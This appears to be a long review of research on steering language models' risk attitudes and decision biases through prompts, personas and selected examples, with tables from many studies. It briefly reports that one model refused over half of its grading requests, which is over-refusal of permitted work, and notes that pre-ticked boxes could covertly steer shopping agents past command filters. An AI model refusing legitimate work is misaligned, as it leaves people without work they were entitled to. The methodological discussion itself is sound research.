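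| Representativeness | Weight of a company's story relative to its accounts | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.65 |
| Disposition effect | Rate of selling winners divided by rate of selling losers | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 |
| Overconfidence | How often an "80% sure" range contains the answer | 47% | 30% | 65% |
| Anchoring | Correlation between an arbitrary starting figure and the estimate | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Some of these summary figures from the paper make the method look more effective than it typically was. The jump in lambda is from GPT-4o mini, which changed the most. The 61% for herding matches the average of the four models, but the 90% is the highest single result, and the four-model average under the herding profile was 83%.

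Loss aversion, herding and extrapolation all overshot the human level. A milder profile might match it, but the experiment included only one strength of each profile. The taste for long shots and the weight given to stories rose but stayed below human levels, though neither rose in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The profiles hardly changed the disposition effect, which is people's tendency to sell winning shares more readily than losing ones. The models did the reverse with or without a profile. Yee and Koh suggest that models lack the emotional attachment behind this tendency. But none of the six profiles described it, so the models may instead have had no instruction to follow.

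The prompt made the models more overconfident, as intended, but also less like people, because they were already more overconfident than people are. It is therefore useful for creating an overconfident character but not for simulating investors. Anchoring also started above the human level and rose slightly, yet the paper classes it among its strongest results. The models anchored even where it made no sense. In one test, an asset was priced at $200, but its issuer had just gone bankrupt, leaving a liquidation value of $5. Any valuation up to $10 counted as a pass. Pass rates on ten tests of this kind ranged from 8% to 18%.

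### Asking for a human answer

A researcher can ask the model to behave like a study participant rather than a particular investor. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested how explicit that request should be. They had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then make one of three decisions: how to divide a road-safety budget, which investment to hold, or which college job to take. For some people, one option was already in place. Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option for that reason.

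The models then received each participant's demographic details and conversation and had to make the same decision. The prompt came in three levels:

- Level 1 said only, "You are a participant in a research study."
- Level 2 specified a human participant and asked for answers "as naturally as you would in everyday life".
- Level 3 told the model to "be highly susceptible to cognitive biases", named framing, status quo bias and anchoring, and encouraged intuitive, sometimes irrational judgements.

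*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a second paper with the same human data, added 548 people and three framing tasks. One was a choice between two plans, modelled on a famous problem about a disease outbreak. Another gave the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes. The third was a choice between car and public transport for a trip, with or without a remark about sustainability.

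Both papers measure a bias with Cohen's *h*, which compares the share choosing an option under two versions of the task:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

A change from 50% to 70% gives an *h* of 0.41, and a change from 1% to 99% gives 2.74. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, after a short, easy conversation.

| Task | People | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
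|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (status quo) | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| College job (status quo) | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |
| Two plans (framing) | 0.21 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Restaurant (framing) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Car or public transport (framing) | 0.23 | 2.22 | 2.09 | 0.35 |

On the investment task, level 3 produced an almost total bias where people had shown none. This result is less secure than it looks because the choice rates printed for the task would mean that people had a large bias, with 74% picking the moderate-risk investment when they already held it and 22% when they held the other one. These rates fit the reported effect of 0.08 only if one group's rates are mislabeled. The restaurant task doesn't have this problem, and level 3 also produced a strong bias there, while the human effect was too small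 to distinguish from chance.

Pilli and Nallur attribute the exaggeration to "alignment overfitting", meaning that the model responds too strongly to the apparent intent of the prompt. The set-up suggests how this happens. A bias in a human population usually changes only some people's choices, whereas an instruction to be highly susceptible applies to every simulated person. The models also ran at temperature 0, which can turn a moderate preference into a nearly unanimous choice.

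The wording of level 3 may also matter. The term "status quo bias" implies a particular answer, which is to keep what you have. "Framing" doesn't imply one, because the prompt includes only one version of the task and doesn't show which option the other version would favour. This would fit the results on the two framing tasks where level 3 came closer to human decisions than the milder prompts did, but it doesn't explain the restaurant task, where the bias grew with each level.

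The milder prompts were also inaccurate. When the prompt did not mention bias, GPT-4.1 favoured the current college job about six times as strongly as people did, measured by *h*. The papers' main score does not show this difference because it records only whether a bias is present. Across the six tasks, each after an easy or a demanding conversation, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on whether a bias was present in 75% of cases at levels 1 and 2 and 58% at level 3. People showed a bias in half of the cases, so a model that was biased every time would have scored 50%.

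The order was reversed for GPT-5, also from 2025, which agreed with people in 33% of cases at level 1, 42% at level 2 and 67% at level 3. A prompt that makes one model exaggerate a bias may be necessary for another to show it at all, so it isn't safe to assume that a human-participant prompt that works for one model will work for another.

The personal details contributed little. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' side of the conversation with random text, the accuracy of GPT-4.1's predictions barely changed. Removing the demographic details left its agreement with the human pattern at 75% for the first two levels. The model could predict what people generally do in these tasks, but adding a participant's age, country and taste in music did little to tailor its predictions to that person.

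### Changing the task and not the instructions

The wording of a task can change a model's decisions even without any instruction, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the type of model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, the newest from late 2025, with 360 people in the United States. The study used three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, the sign of the payoffs, how the prompt conveyed the odds, and whether it asked for an explanation.

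The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained extensively to work through mathematical problems, chose much as if they were following a rule of picking the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation with this rule was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For people it was 0.14, probably because people tend to depart from the rule on gambles of this kind. None of the leading models chose much like people. The closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with human choices.

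#### Gains and losses

One question offers a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 3,500, and its mirrored version turns both amounts into losses. Reasoning models responded consistently to the two versions, while conversational models were highly sensitive to the change from gains to losses. People's responses were closer to those of the reasoning models, which is surprising because so much of the psychology of risk concerns gains and losses.

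Part of that surprise may come from arithmetic. When the prompt stated the odds, people as a group chose between losses almost at random. A group rate near 50% can be at most about 50 points away from any prediction, but a model that always gives the same answer can be 100 points away.

The measure of consistency is also debatable. A chooser scores as consistent by taking the gamble on gains and the sure option on losses, or the reverse. A cautious person who always takes the sure option would get the lowest possible score on this pair. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so a chooser can treat them differently without being swayed by the wording.

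The two-plans task in the table above is a purer test of wording, and its results are similar. At level 1, the effect was 1.77 for GPT-4.1 and 0.21 for people. After a demanding conversation, it rose to 2.45 for GPT-4.1 and 0.73 for people. The 2026 models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested hardly responded to most rewordings of a gamble, so models seem to be becoming less sensitive to wording as they reason more.

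#### Stated odds or a history of outcomes

A prompt can state the odds of a bet, or it can list past results and leave the model to work out the odds. For a coin toss that wins 6 or loses 5, a list such as +6, −5, −5, +6 would replace the words "a fair coin". Ge and colleagues used lists of 20 and 100 results.

The leading reasoning models shifted moderately when given a history, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 remained close to the calculator. Smaller open reasoning models often shifted a lot. The conversational models moved far from the calculator and somewhat closer to people. People, by contrast, chose more like the calculator when they saw a history.

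A list of results may not represent the bet accurately, though. An outcome with a 10% chance will be missing from about 12% of lists of 20 results, and those lists give a model no evidence that the outcome is possible. Many models came closer to the calculator with 100 results than with 20, which is consistent with sampling error being part of the problem.

#### A request to explain

Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the calculator. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back, which would be surprising if explaining worked by making the model reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the calculator with either request, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed.

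The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. If a model answers in that order without hidden reasoning, it chooses the letter before it writes the explanation, so any effect on the choice must come from the request for an explanation rather than the explanation itself. Ge and colleagues did not test the opposite order. They also did not ask people for every type of explanation, so the comparison with humans is incomplete.

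#### Preset defaults

The status quo tasks test the effect of a preset default, and GPT-4.1's response to the default depended on the options. At level 1, it strongly preferred the current college job, preferred the current budget about twice as strongly as people did, and had almost no preference for the current investment. In 2024, Cherep and colleagues reported that earlier models were much more susceptible than people to a preselected option and other common nudges.

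This matters for agents that shop or fill in forms for a user. A website can steer such an agent with a pre-ticked box instead of an instruction, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands would miss it.

### How far an instruction can push

Explicit, opposed instructions can change a model's answers much more than the incidental effects of wording described above. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, which used questions with higher stakes than coin tosses. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as freedom of movement or the right to education, in exchange for something like public safety. Eleven models from 2023 to 2025 responded in free text, and GPT-4.1 graded each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

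One system prompt cast the model as "a staunch defender of individual rights and personal freedoms", and the other as "a staunch defender of government authority and social control". In English, the average gap between the two was 3.10 points out of a possible 4.

Gemma 3 27B moved the most. With no system prompt, its average was 2.27, the second lowest of all the models, and an auditor who tested only this baseline would have rated it among the strongest supporters of human rights. When the prompt told it to defend authority, its average rose close to 5. Claude Sonnet 4 moved the least and stayed at about 2.4 even with that prompt. The baseline score therefore did not predict how easily a prompt could move a model.

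Both prompts demand advocacy "above all else", so a large gap partly measures how willing a model is to play an advocate. A milder pair would be more informative about ordinary use. The grading is also approximate. On a sample of 100 responses, two human graders gave the same score 56% of the time, but were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

In the scenarios, the models' answers also changed without any instruction to change them. Models endorsed restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The score for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the ChatGPT generation of 2022 and 2023, rose from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. Translation changes only the framing, since the facts stay the same. Mentioning a natural disaster also raised endorsement of severe restrictions, but a disaster is a new fact and may be a good reason to answer differently.

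#### Prompts beside retraining

A prompt can shift a model's decisions a lot without shifting them precisely. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compares prompts with retraining on six small open models, mostly from 2024. The first test was a 13-question risk-tolerance survey designed for financial clients. A score of 18 or less counts as low tolerance and 33 or more as high. The researchers used five wordings each of a neutral, a cautious and an aggressive prompt.

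| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 |

Every model's score moved in the intended direction, both up and down. The two models with "Instruct" in their names, which had extra training in following instructions, moved the most. The cautious prompts brought their scores close to 13, the lowest possible on the survey.

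The second test, which required more precision, checked whether the model could follow a mathematical formula for an attitude to risk. The researchers used the formula to label thousands of choices between two lotteries, then tested the model on new lotteries. Placing up to 40 labelled choices in the prompt did not improve accuracy, but retraining the model did. The better of two retraining methods, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to favour the labelled answer over the alternative. It reached accuracies between 85% and 98%, depending on the model and the formula. The formulas contain some randomness, so even a perfect copy would have scored between 94% and nearly 100%.

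The paper concludes that prompts change risk attitudes qualitatively and retraining changes them quantitatively. This is plausible, but the comparison is not quite direct, because the paper tested character prompts with the survey, and labelled examples and retrained models with the lotteries. The retrained models changed most on questions about financial risk and much less on questions about health, ethics, recreation or social life, so a user who wants general caution might get more of it from a sentence in the prompt than from retraining.

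### Choosing a method

A direct instruction is the natural first choice for a user with a fixed priority. It is short, easy to reverse when testing the opposite priority, and less likely than an assigned character to introduce unintended traits. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how much weight the priority should get, but the writer can add this by stating how many times more a loss should count than a gain. Medical triage suits this kind of instruction because missing an emergency and raising a false alarm cause different amounts of harm.

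A character makes more sense when the attitude is hard to put into numbers, or when different runs should stand for different people. Judging by the investor profiles, it is better to start with a mild description, since a vivid one can turn an average investor into one of the most cautious in the population. It also helps to write several characters with the same attitude but different ages and jobs. If only the retiree refuses the lose-5 toss, the model may be responding to something other than caution.

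To simulate human participants, a researcher should first try a plain request that doesn't name the bias under study. Naming the bias gives away the expected result, so a match with human decisions shows little more than that the model can follow instructions. If a reasoning model solves every task by calculation, a more explicit prompt may be necessary, but the researcher has to use human data to decide how strong to make it.

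Framing is a poor steering tool because its effect can be very large on one model and absent on another. In the GPT-4.1 results, it varied just as much between tasks on the same model. Framing is more useful for checking instructions, since one that works only when the prompt describes the toss in terms of losses will probably fail when a user describes it differently.

Some failures are obvious from the output. Yee and Koh dropped Gemini 2.5 Flash because 15% to 25% of its replies had formatting problems and about 8% broke off mid-sentence. The reasoning models in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* sometimes gave a separate recommendation for each of several scenarios, or reasoned at length and never answered. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as their grader, but it refused more than half the time. Written reasoning can also show that a model mentions its cautious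 role and then calculates the expected value anyway.

The more serious failures produce replies that look reasonable. A cautious investor could sensibly reject the lose-5 toss, but a model that has started to reject everything would reject it too. The lose-2 toss distinguishes the two cases, because a moderately cautious model should still accept it. It is just as hard to tell from a single reply that a prompt has shifted the model's choices in the wrong direction.

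## Steering with chosen examples

An instruction to be cautious doesn't specify how cautious to be. Examples can be more exact, because a handful of accepted and refused bets shows how favorable a bet must be before the chooser accepts it. But examples also contain information the researcher didn't mean to give, such as how often the answer was "accept" and which answer came last. A model may respond to these patterns instead of the content of the bets, and its choice rate alone won't show which it is responding to.

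### Three things called examples

Researchers use the word "examples" for solved cases, for records of one person's decisions, and for summaries of how a group behaved.

A solved case is a task followed by the answer the researcher wants. The researcher writes or picks every case, so the set can show a tendency more clearly than any real person's decisions would. Solved cases can also teach the model a step that comes before the decision, such as scoring how urgent a symptom is.

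A model can be given a record of one person's actual decisions, contradictions included, and asked to predict the next one, such as a bidder's next bid in an auction. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, tested this with 192 Swiss members of parliament. For each politician, they gave models the answers to 60 political questions and asked for the answer to one more. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, was right 88.8% of the time, averaged over seven target questions. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 61.6%. The much smaller 8B version scored only 64.1%, so a small model may learn very little about a person from their record.

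A group summary gives the share of people who chose each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed models the five survey questions most similar to the new one, along with how a group such as Democrats had answered them. A summary doesn't determine what a single reply should be. If 60% of a group refused a toss, a model could refuse it in 60% of runs, or refuse it every time, as the majority did. The models Meister and colleagues tested were better at stating a group's percentages than at producing answers in those proportions.

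### Building two mirrored sets

The researcher starts with more candidate cases than the prompt can hold and sets the test cases aside before choosing any examples. The researcher also has to remove near copies of the test cases from the candidates, since the lose-5 toss is still the same case when its amounts are in euros.

Each remaining candidate then needs a score for the tendency the researcher wants to show. For coin tosses, the researcher can calculate the score. Refusing to risk $8 to win $12 is informative because it implies a lambda of at least 12/8 = 1.5. Agreeing to risk $5 to win $15 is less informative, since it implies only that lambda is at most 3, which is true of nearly everyone. For tasks without a formula, several people can rate how cautious each decision is, ideally without knowing what the ratings are for.

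The two sets should match in topic, length and stakes, and contain each answer equally often. Here is a pair for the coin tosses.

| Cautious set | Answer | Bold set | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 15, lose 5 | accept | Win 5, lose 15 | reject |
| Win 14, lose 6 | accept | Win 6, lose 14 | reject |
| Win 12, lose 8 | reject | Win 8, lose 12 | accept |
| Win 11, lose 9 | reject | Win 9, lose 11 | accept |

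Each row swaps the win with the loss and reverses the answer. The cautious answers fit a lambda between 1.5 and 2.33, and the bold ones fit a lambda between 0.43 and 0.67. A model that picked up the cautious tendency would accept the lose-2 toss and refuse the lose-4 toss and everything worse. A model that picked up the bold tendency would accept all six tosses. Both sets contain two of each answer, so a model could not tell them apart by counting answers alone.

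The match is imperfect because the cautious tosses all make money on average and the bold ones all lose money. A model could conclude that the bold chooser is bad at arithmetic. Using the same tosses in both sets would remove this difference, but the bold chooser would have to accept more of them than the cautious one, so the answers would no longer balance. The researcher can run both designs and trust a shift that appears in both. If the answers are letters, swapping the meanings of A and B between examples also helps.

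The order of the examples also needs care. As printed, the cautious set ends with a refusal and the bold set with an acceptance, so a model that merely repeated the last answer would look perfectly steered. Four examples have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each example last once. The block of examples should also stay in the same part of the prompt, because *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) treats the block's location as a separate source of bias.

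### Rules for selecting examples

With hundreds of candidates, researchers often let a rule do the choosing.

Selection by similarity turns each text into a list of numbers and picks the examples whose numbers are closest to those of the new case. It favours examples on the same topic, and the set changes with every case. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that every example can be relevant while the set as a whole leaves out something the model needs. For the lose-5 toss, the nearest examples might all be refusals of similar bets, so the model would see no bets that this chooser accepts.

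Selection by diversity sorts the candidate examples into clusters and takes one from near the centre of each. This gives a more varied set, but the method doesn't check whether the examples show the intended tendency.

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, proposed a rule that does check. They wanted a model to answer as a given persona, such as an agreeable or a narcissistic one, when asked whether it would make a certain statement. They retrained a copy of the model on statements about the persona and scored each candidate statement *x* by

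$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{persona}}(x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

The two terms are the log-probabilities that the retrained copy and the original model assign to the text. Statements score highest when they are typical of the persona but unlikely to come from the original model. The retrained copy only selects the examples, and the original model still gives the answers.

The same idea works for coin tosses. Suppose a cautious chooser has a lambda of 2, a calculating one has a lambda of 1, and both follow the fitted curve from the baseline measurements, with a kappa of 0.5. The cautious chooser refuses to risk $8 for $12 in 88% of cases and the calculating one in 12%, so the cautious chooser is 7.4 times as likely to refuse. Both would almost always refuse to risk $15 for $5, so that refusal does almost nothing to tell them apart, even though it looks just as cautious.

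Choi and Li tested the rules on 99 personas with three examples per prompt. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, gave the persona's answer to new statements.

| Selection rule | Choosing from all statements | Choosing only statements that fit the persona |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.5% | |
| Random | 79.7% | 91.5% |
| Diversity | 78.2% | 92.1% |
| Similarity | 84.6% | 92.4% |
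| PICLe | 88.1% | 93.1% |

PICLe beat random selection by more than 8 points in the first comparison and by less than 2 in the second, so knowing which statements fit the persona mattered more than having a clever selection rule. In most steering tasks a person can supply that knowledge, which is easier than retraining a model and reading its probabilities, as PICLe requires.

Choosing examples by similarity did worse on newer models. *IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared the selection rules on questionnaires and on freer tasks such as story writing. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.7 without examples, 66.7 with similar examples and 77.4 with PICLe. For Mistral-7B, similar examples lowered the score from 68.1 to 62.4. Bai and colleagues attribute this to what they call superficial elicitation, in which a model copies the surface patterns of the examples without taking on the trait. They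 were promoting a rival method, a short self-description written and refined by a model, which scored 83.4 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Whatever rule selects the examples, the researcher should count how often each answer appears among them. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that when another Bayesian rule picked 128 examples for a four-option test, the correct answer was A in 8 of them, B in none, C in 45 and D in 75.

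### One example or many

More examples usually help if they all show the same thing. When Choi and Li picked examples at random from all statements, the score rose from 79.7% with three examples to 87.9% with ten.

Ross and colleagues found an exception with a 2023 version of GPT-4. Telling the model to be averse to risk or loss did not reliably change its behaviour. A single worked example did change it, whether the example showed a gamble with only losses, to teach loss aversion, or one with only gains, to teach risk aversion. But when the prompt contained both examples, GPT-4 mixed up the two lessons, and the shift weakened or disappeared.

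This experiment is small, with ten runs per gamble. Its loss aversion example contained no gains, so the model more likely learned an attitude to risk among losses than loss aversion itself. It seems safer for each set of examples to teach one tendency, using the kind of gamble that will appear in the test.

Examples are also a poor way to teach an exact formula, as the labelled lottery choices in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* showed.

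### When the labels do the steering

Examples can change a model's decisions regardless of what they are about. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three biases identified in earlier work. Majority bias favours the answer that appears most often in the prompt, recency bias favours answers near its end, and common-token bias favours words that were frequent in the training text.

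Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured the first of these in a model that grades other models' work. Llama 3.1 8B compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers and accepted or rejected each one. Its prompt contained four graded examples, and the researchers varied how many of the four were marked as accepted. The 200 answers to be graded stayed the same within each benchmark.

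| Acceptances among the four examples | Accepted on NExT-QA (people: 56.5%) | Accepted on MSVD-QA (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 (two different sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

The judge became far more lenient when three of its four examples were acceptances, but it did not become stricter when three were rejections. About half of the extra acceptances were mistakes. On NExT-QA, the lenient judge accepted 66 answers that people rejected, compared with 33 and 40 for the two balanced sets of examples. It rejected only 7 answers that people accepted.

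Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting, which made it easier for the lopsided examples to push it that way. Their table shows little sign of this lean, since with balanced examples the judge accepted about as often as people did. They did not record the probabilities that could settle the question. The jump in acceptance was also measured with only one set of four examples, which had a different mix of question types from the other sets.

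A lopsided set doesn't always have this effect. In the second column of Choi and Li's results, every example had the answer "yes", and half of the test statements called for "no". A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 50%, but the scores were above 90%. How far labels can override content seems to depend on the model and the task, so it needs checking each time. If a researcher used three acceptances to steer a model like the lenient judge in one direction and three refusals to steer it in the other, the model would seem easy to make bolder and impossible to make more cautious.

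Results also depend on which examples a researcher happens to draw. In another part of the experiment, Ahmad and colleagues put a single example in the prompts of both the model that answered the questions and the judge. Across five draws, the share of accepted answers on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%. In the first draw, adding an example appeared to raise the score by 16 points, but the average gain over all five was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They recommend balancing the labels and averaging over at least four draws.

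#### The last example

When Haller and colleagues shuffled or removed some of the 60 answers in a politician's record, the last answer strongly influenced the model's reply. *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical problems with images, shows a similar recency effect. In a test of 69 problems where at least one example had the same answer as the new question, models did better when that example came last.

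In very long prompts, early items may instead have more influence than later ones. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) covers prompts with 100 to 2,000 items, where models were generally more accurate if the items with the majority label came first. Researchers therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the last example always has the most influence, and varying the order is safer.

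#### A control for labels and format

To find out why examples made models less sensitive to rewording, Haller and colleagues kept the 60 questions but replaced the politician's answers with random ones. Across 50 wordings of each target question, the average "yes" probability of Llama 3.1 70B varied with a standard deviation of 25.7 points without examples, 17.4 with random answers and 14.5 with real ones. Random answers therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement, probably by showing the model what a valid answer looks like. Real answers still affected the direction of the replies, and in a few cases replacing them with random ones reversed the model's bias.

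Shuffling the example answers makes a better control for steering than randomising them, because shuffling preserves their proportions. In the cautious set, the answers run accept, accept, reject, reject. The control could use the same tosses with the answers reject, accept, accept, reject. This keeps the number of refusals and the last answer the same, but no value of lambda fits someone who refuses to risk $5 for $15 and then risks $6 for $14. If the control moves the model as far as the original set does, the content of the examples did not cause the shift.

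### Examples as evidence

One account of why examples work treats them as evidence about who is choosing. The model starts with some expectation, called a prior, and each example makes some kinds of chooser more likely and others less. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{P(\text{cautious} \mid \text{example})}{P(\text{calculating} \mid \text{example})} = \frac{P(\text{example} \mid \text{cautious})}{P(\text{example} \mid \text{calculating})} \times \frac{P(\text{cautious})}{P(\text{calculating})}$$

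Suppose the model initially gives a 20% chance to the cautious chooser with a lambda of 2 and an 80% chance to the calculating one with a lambda of 1, so the prior odds for the cautious chooser are 0.25. The two refusals in the cautious set multiply these odds by 7.4 and 3.6. The two acceptances multiply them by 0.93 and 0.74, because the calculating chooser is slightly more likely to accept those tosses. The final odds are about 4.6, which gives the cautious chooser a probability of 82%.

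The cautious chooser would accept the lose-5 toss 12% of the time and the calculating one 62%. The predicted acceptance rate, averaged over both, falls from 52% before the examples to 21% after them. The examples include as many acceptances as refusals, so counting labels alone would not explain the drop. This account also explains why Choi and Li score examples by likelihood ratio, the number that multiplies the odds.

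#### Guessing the next flip

It is hard to know what a model's prior is for personalities, but flips of a biased coin are simple enough to test. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked small open models from 2023 and 2024 to predict the next flip. There was no bet involved. If the prior is worth α heads and β tails, and the prompt then shows *n* flips with *k* heads, a Bayesian predicts heads with probability

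$$\hat{p} = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

If a model's prior is equivalent to 7 heads and 3 tails, it predicts a 70% chance of heads. Ten flips with 2 heads lower that prediction to 9/20, or 45%. A hundred flips with 20 heads would instead lower it to 27/110, or about 25%, because the prior matters less as examples accumulate.

All of the models started with a bias towards heads. Stating the odds in words, as in "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time", had little effect on models without instruction training, which mostly still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Models with instruction training did better, especially when the stated odds were 0% or 100%. Showing actual flips worked better than stating the odds. As few as three flips clearly changed Llama 3.1 8B's predictions, but even a hundred did not bring it fully to the right probability.

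Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin halfway through a sequence, from 75% heads to 25%. The models' predictions followed the change too quickly for the formula above, which gives every flip equal weight. A modified version fitted much better. It multiplies α and β by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip, so that older flips gradually fade:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + 1 \text{ after heads}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + 1 \text{ after tails}$$

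The other count is only multiplied by γ. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. The last-example effect appears here too. With four examples and the prior left out, the last example would carry 30% of the total weight in the first model and 56% in the second.

The paper's title overstates the result for models with such a short memory. After a long run of heads, a γ of 0.47 means that one tail cuts the predicted chance of heads from nearly 100% to 47%. A Bayesian who believed the coin's bias was constant would barely change the prediction. Someone who thought the bias might change at any moment could reasonably discount old flips, but only a very unstable coin would justify discounting them this fast. Instruction training did not always shorten the memory, since it raised γ from 0.69 to 0.91 in Mistral 7B.

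In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found another departure, which depends on model size. They showed 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models frequently approached 0% or 100% when the correct figure was far from either. For someone who wants a moderately cautious model, this is a reason to test example sets of several sizes instead of assuming that a mild set will have a mild effect. Presenting the flips in a single prompt also changed the predictions, mostly in the smaller models.

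Evidence has to be relevant as well as plentiful. A stream of coin flips can't test whether a model can distinguish relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence, because every flip is relevant to predicting the next one. To test this, a researcher has to show the model behaviour that supports no conclusion and see whether it draws one.

### Copying what other people chose

Yechiam and Tarabeih ran such a test, along with several others on how models respond to reports of human decisions. In the coin-toss experiment, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B read about an invented study and then made their own decisions on the same six tosses. One version of the study described loss-averse people, and the other described gain-seeking people, who care less about losses than about gains.

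| Loss on heads (win is always 6) | Accepted in the loss-averse report | Accepted in the gain-seeking report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 85% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 6 | 25% | 65% |
| 7 | 0% | 40% |

The reports also gave the study's size, either 43 or 10,583 people. In a later experiment, the models instead read the abstract of a real meta-analysis and decided on the six tosses plus three with larger losses. Each average below comes from 100 runs.

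| Text in the prompt | Lambda of GPT-4o | Lambda of Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Report on 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Report on 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Report on 43 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a human lambda of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a human lambda of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

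The loss-averse report changed Qwen's lambda a lot, but the gain-seeking report changed it only a little because it was already close to 1.05 without any findings. GPT-4o's lambda started at 1.09 and changed less than Qwen's, so nearly all of its change also came from the loss-averse report.

Judging by its average lambda, Qwen apparently made the majority's choice on almost every toss in almost every run. In the loss-averse report, most people refused every toss from lose-4 onwards. A run that did the same would have a lambda of 1.75, and Qwen averaged 1.74. In the gain-seeking report, most people accepted every toss except lose-7, which corresponds to a lambda of 0.93, and Qwen averaged 0.94 and 0.93. A researcher trying to reproduce a group in which 40% accept the lose-5 toss would therefore get a model that almost never accepts it.

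With the abstracts, GPT-4o became the more responsive of the two models. Its lambda ranged from 1.04 to 1.79, while Qwen's hardly changed. An abstract contains no list of majority answers to copy, so the model has to work out what a given degree of loss aversion implies for each toss. That may be why Qwen responded so little, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. A third abstract, reporting a human lambda of 1.31, produced intermediate results. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its lambda varied less, from 1.08 to 1.52.

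#### Is this copying or inference?

Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy behaviour without reasoning about it. They note that the models adopted loss aversion even though the papers describe it as a bias, and suggest that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. But the prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", which is close to an instruction to act on the paper. A model that found the same abstract in a web search might well ignore it.

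They also argue that a model that reasoned statistically would trust a report on 43 people less than one on 10,583. It should, but the difference may be small. Suppose a model's prior for the lose-5 toss is equivalent to observing 20 people, 60% of whom accept. After the loss-averse report, a Bayesian would predict 46% acceptance if the report covered 43 people and 40% if it covered 10,583. With 100 runs per condition, a 6-point gap on one toss is easy to miss. Using six tosses and two models makes the test more sensitive, but a small sample is still evidence, so finding no difference is weaker support for copying than it looks.

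The best evidence comes from two experiments with invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which the prompt described as equal in value. In one experiment, the models read that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, along with three similar comparisons. These people give up money to get Tenits, so they must like Tenits better. In the other, people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who just wants more money would make the same choice, so it doesn't show a preference for Tenits.

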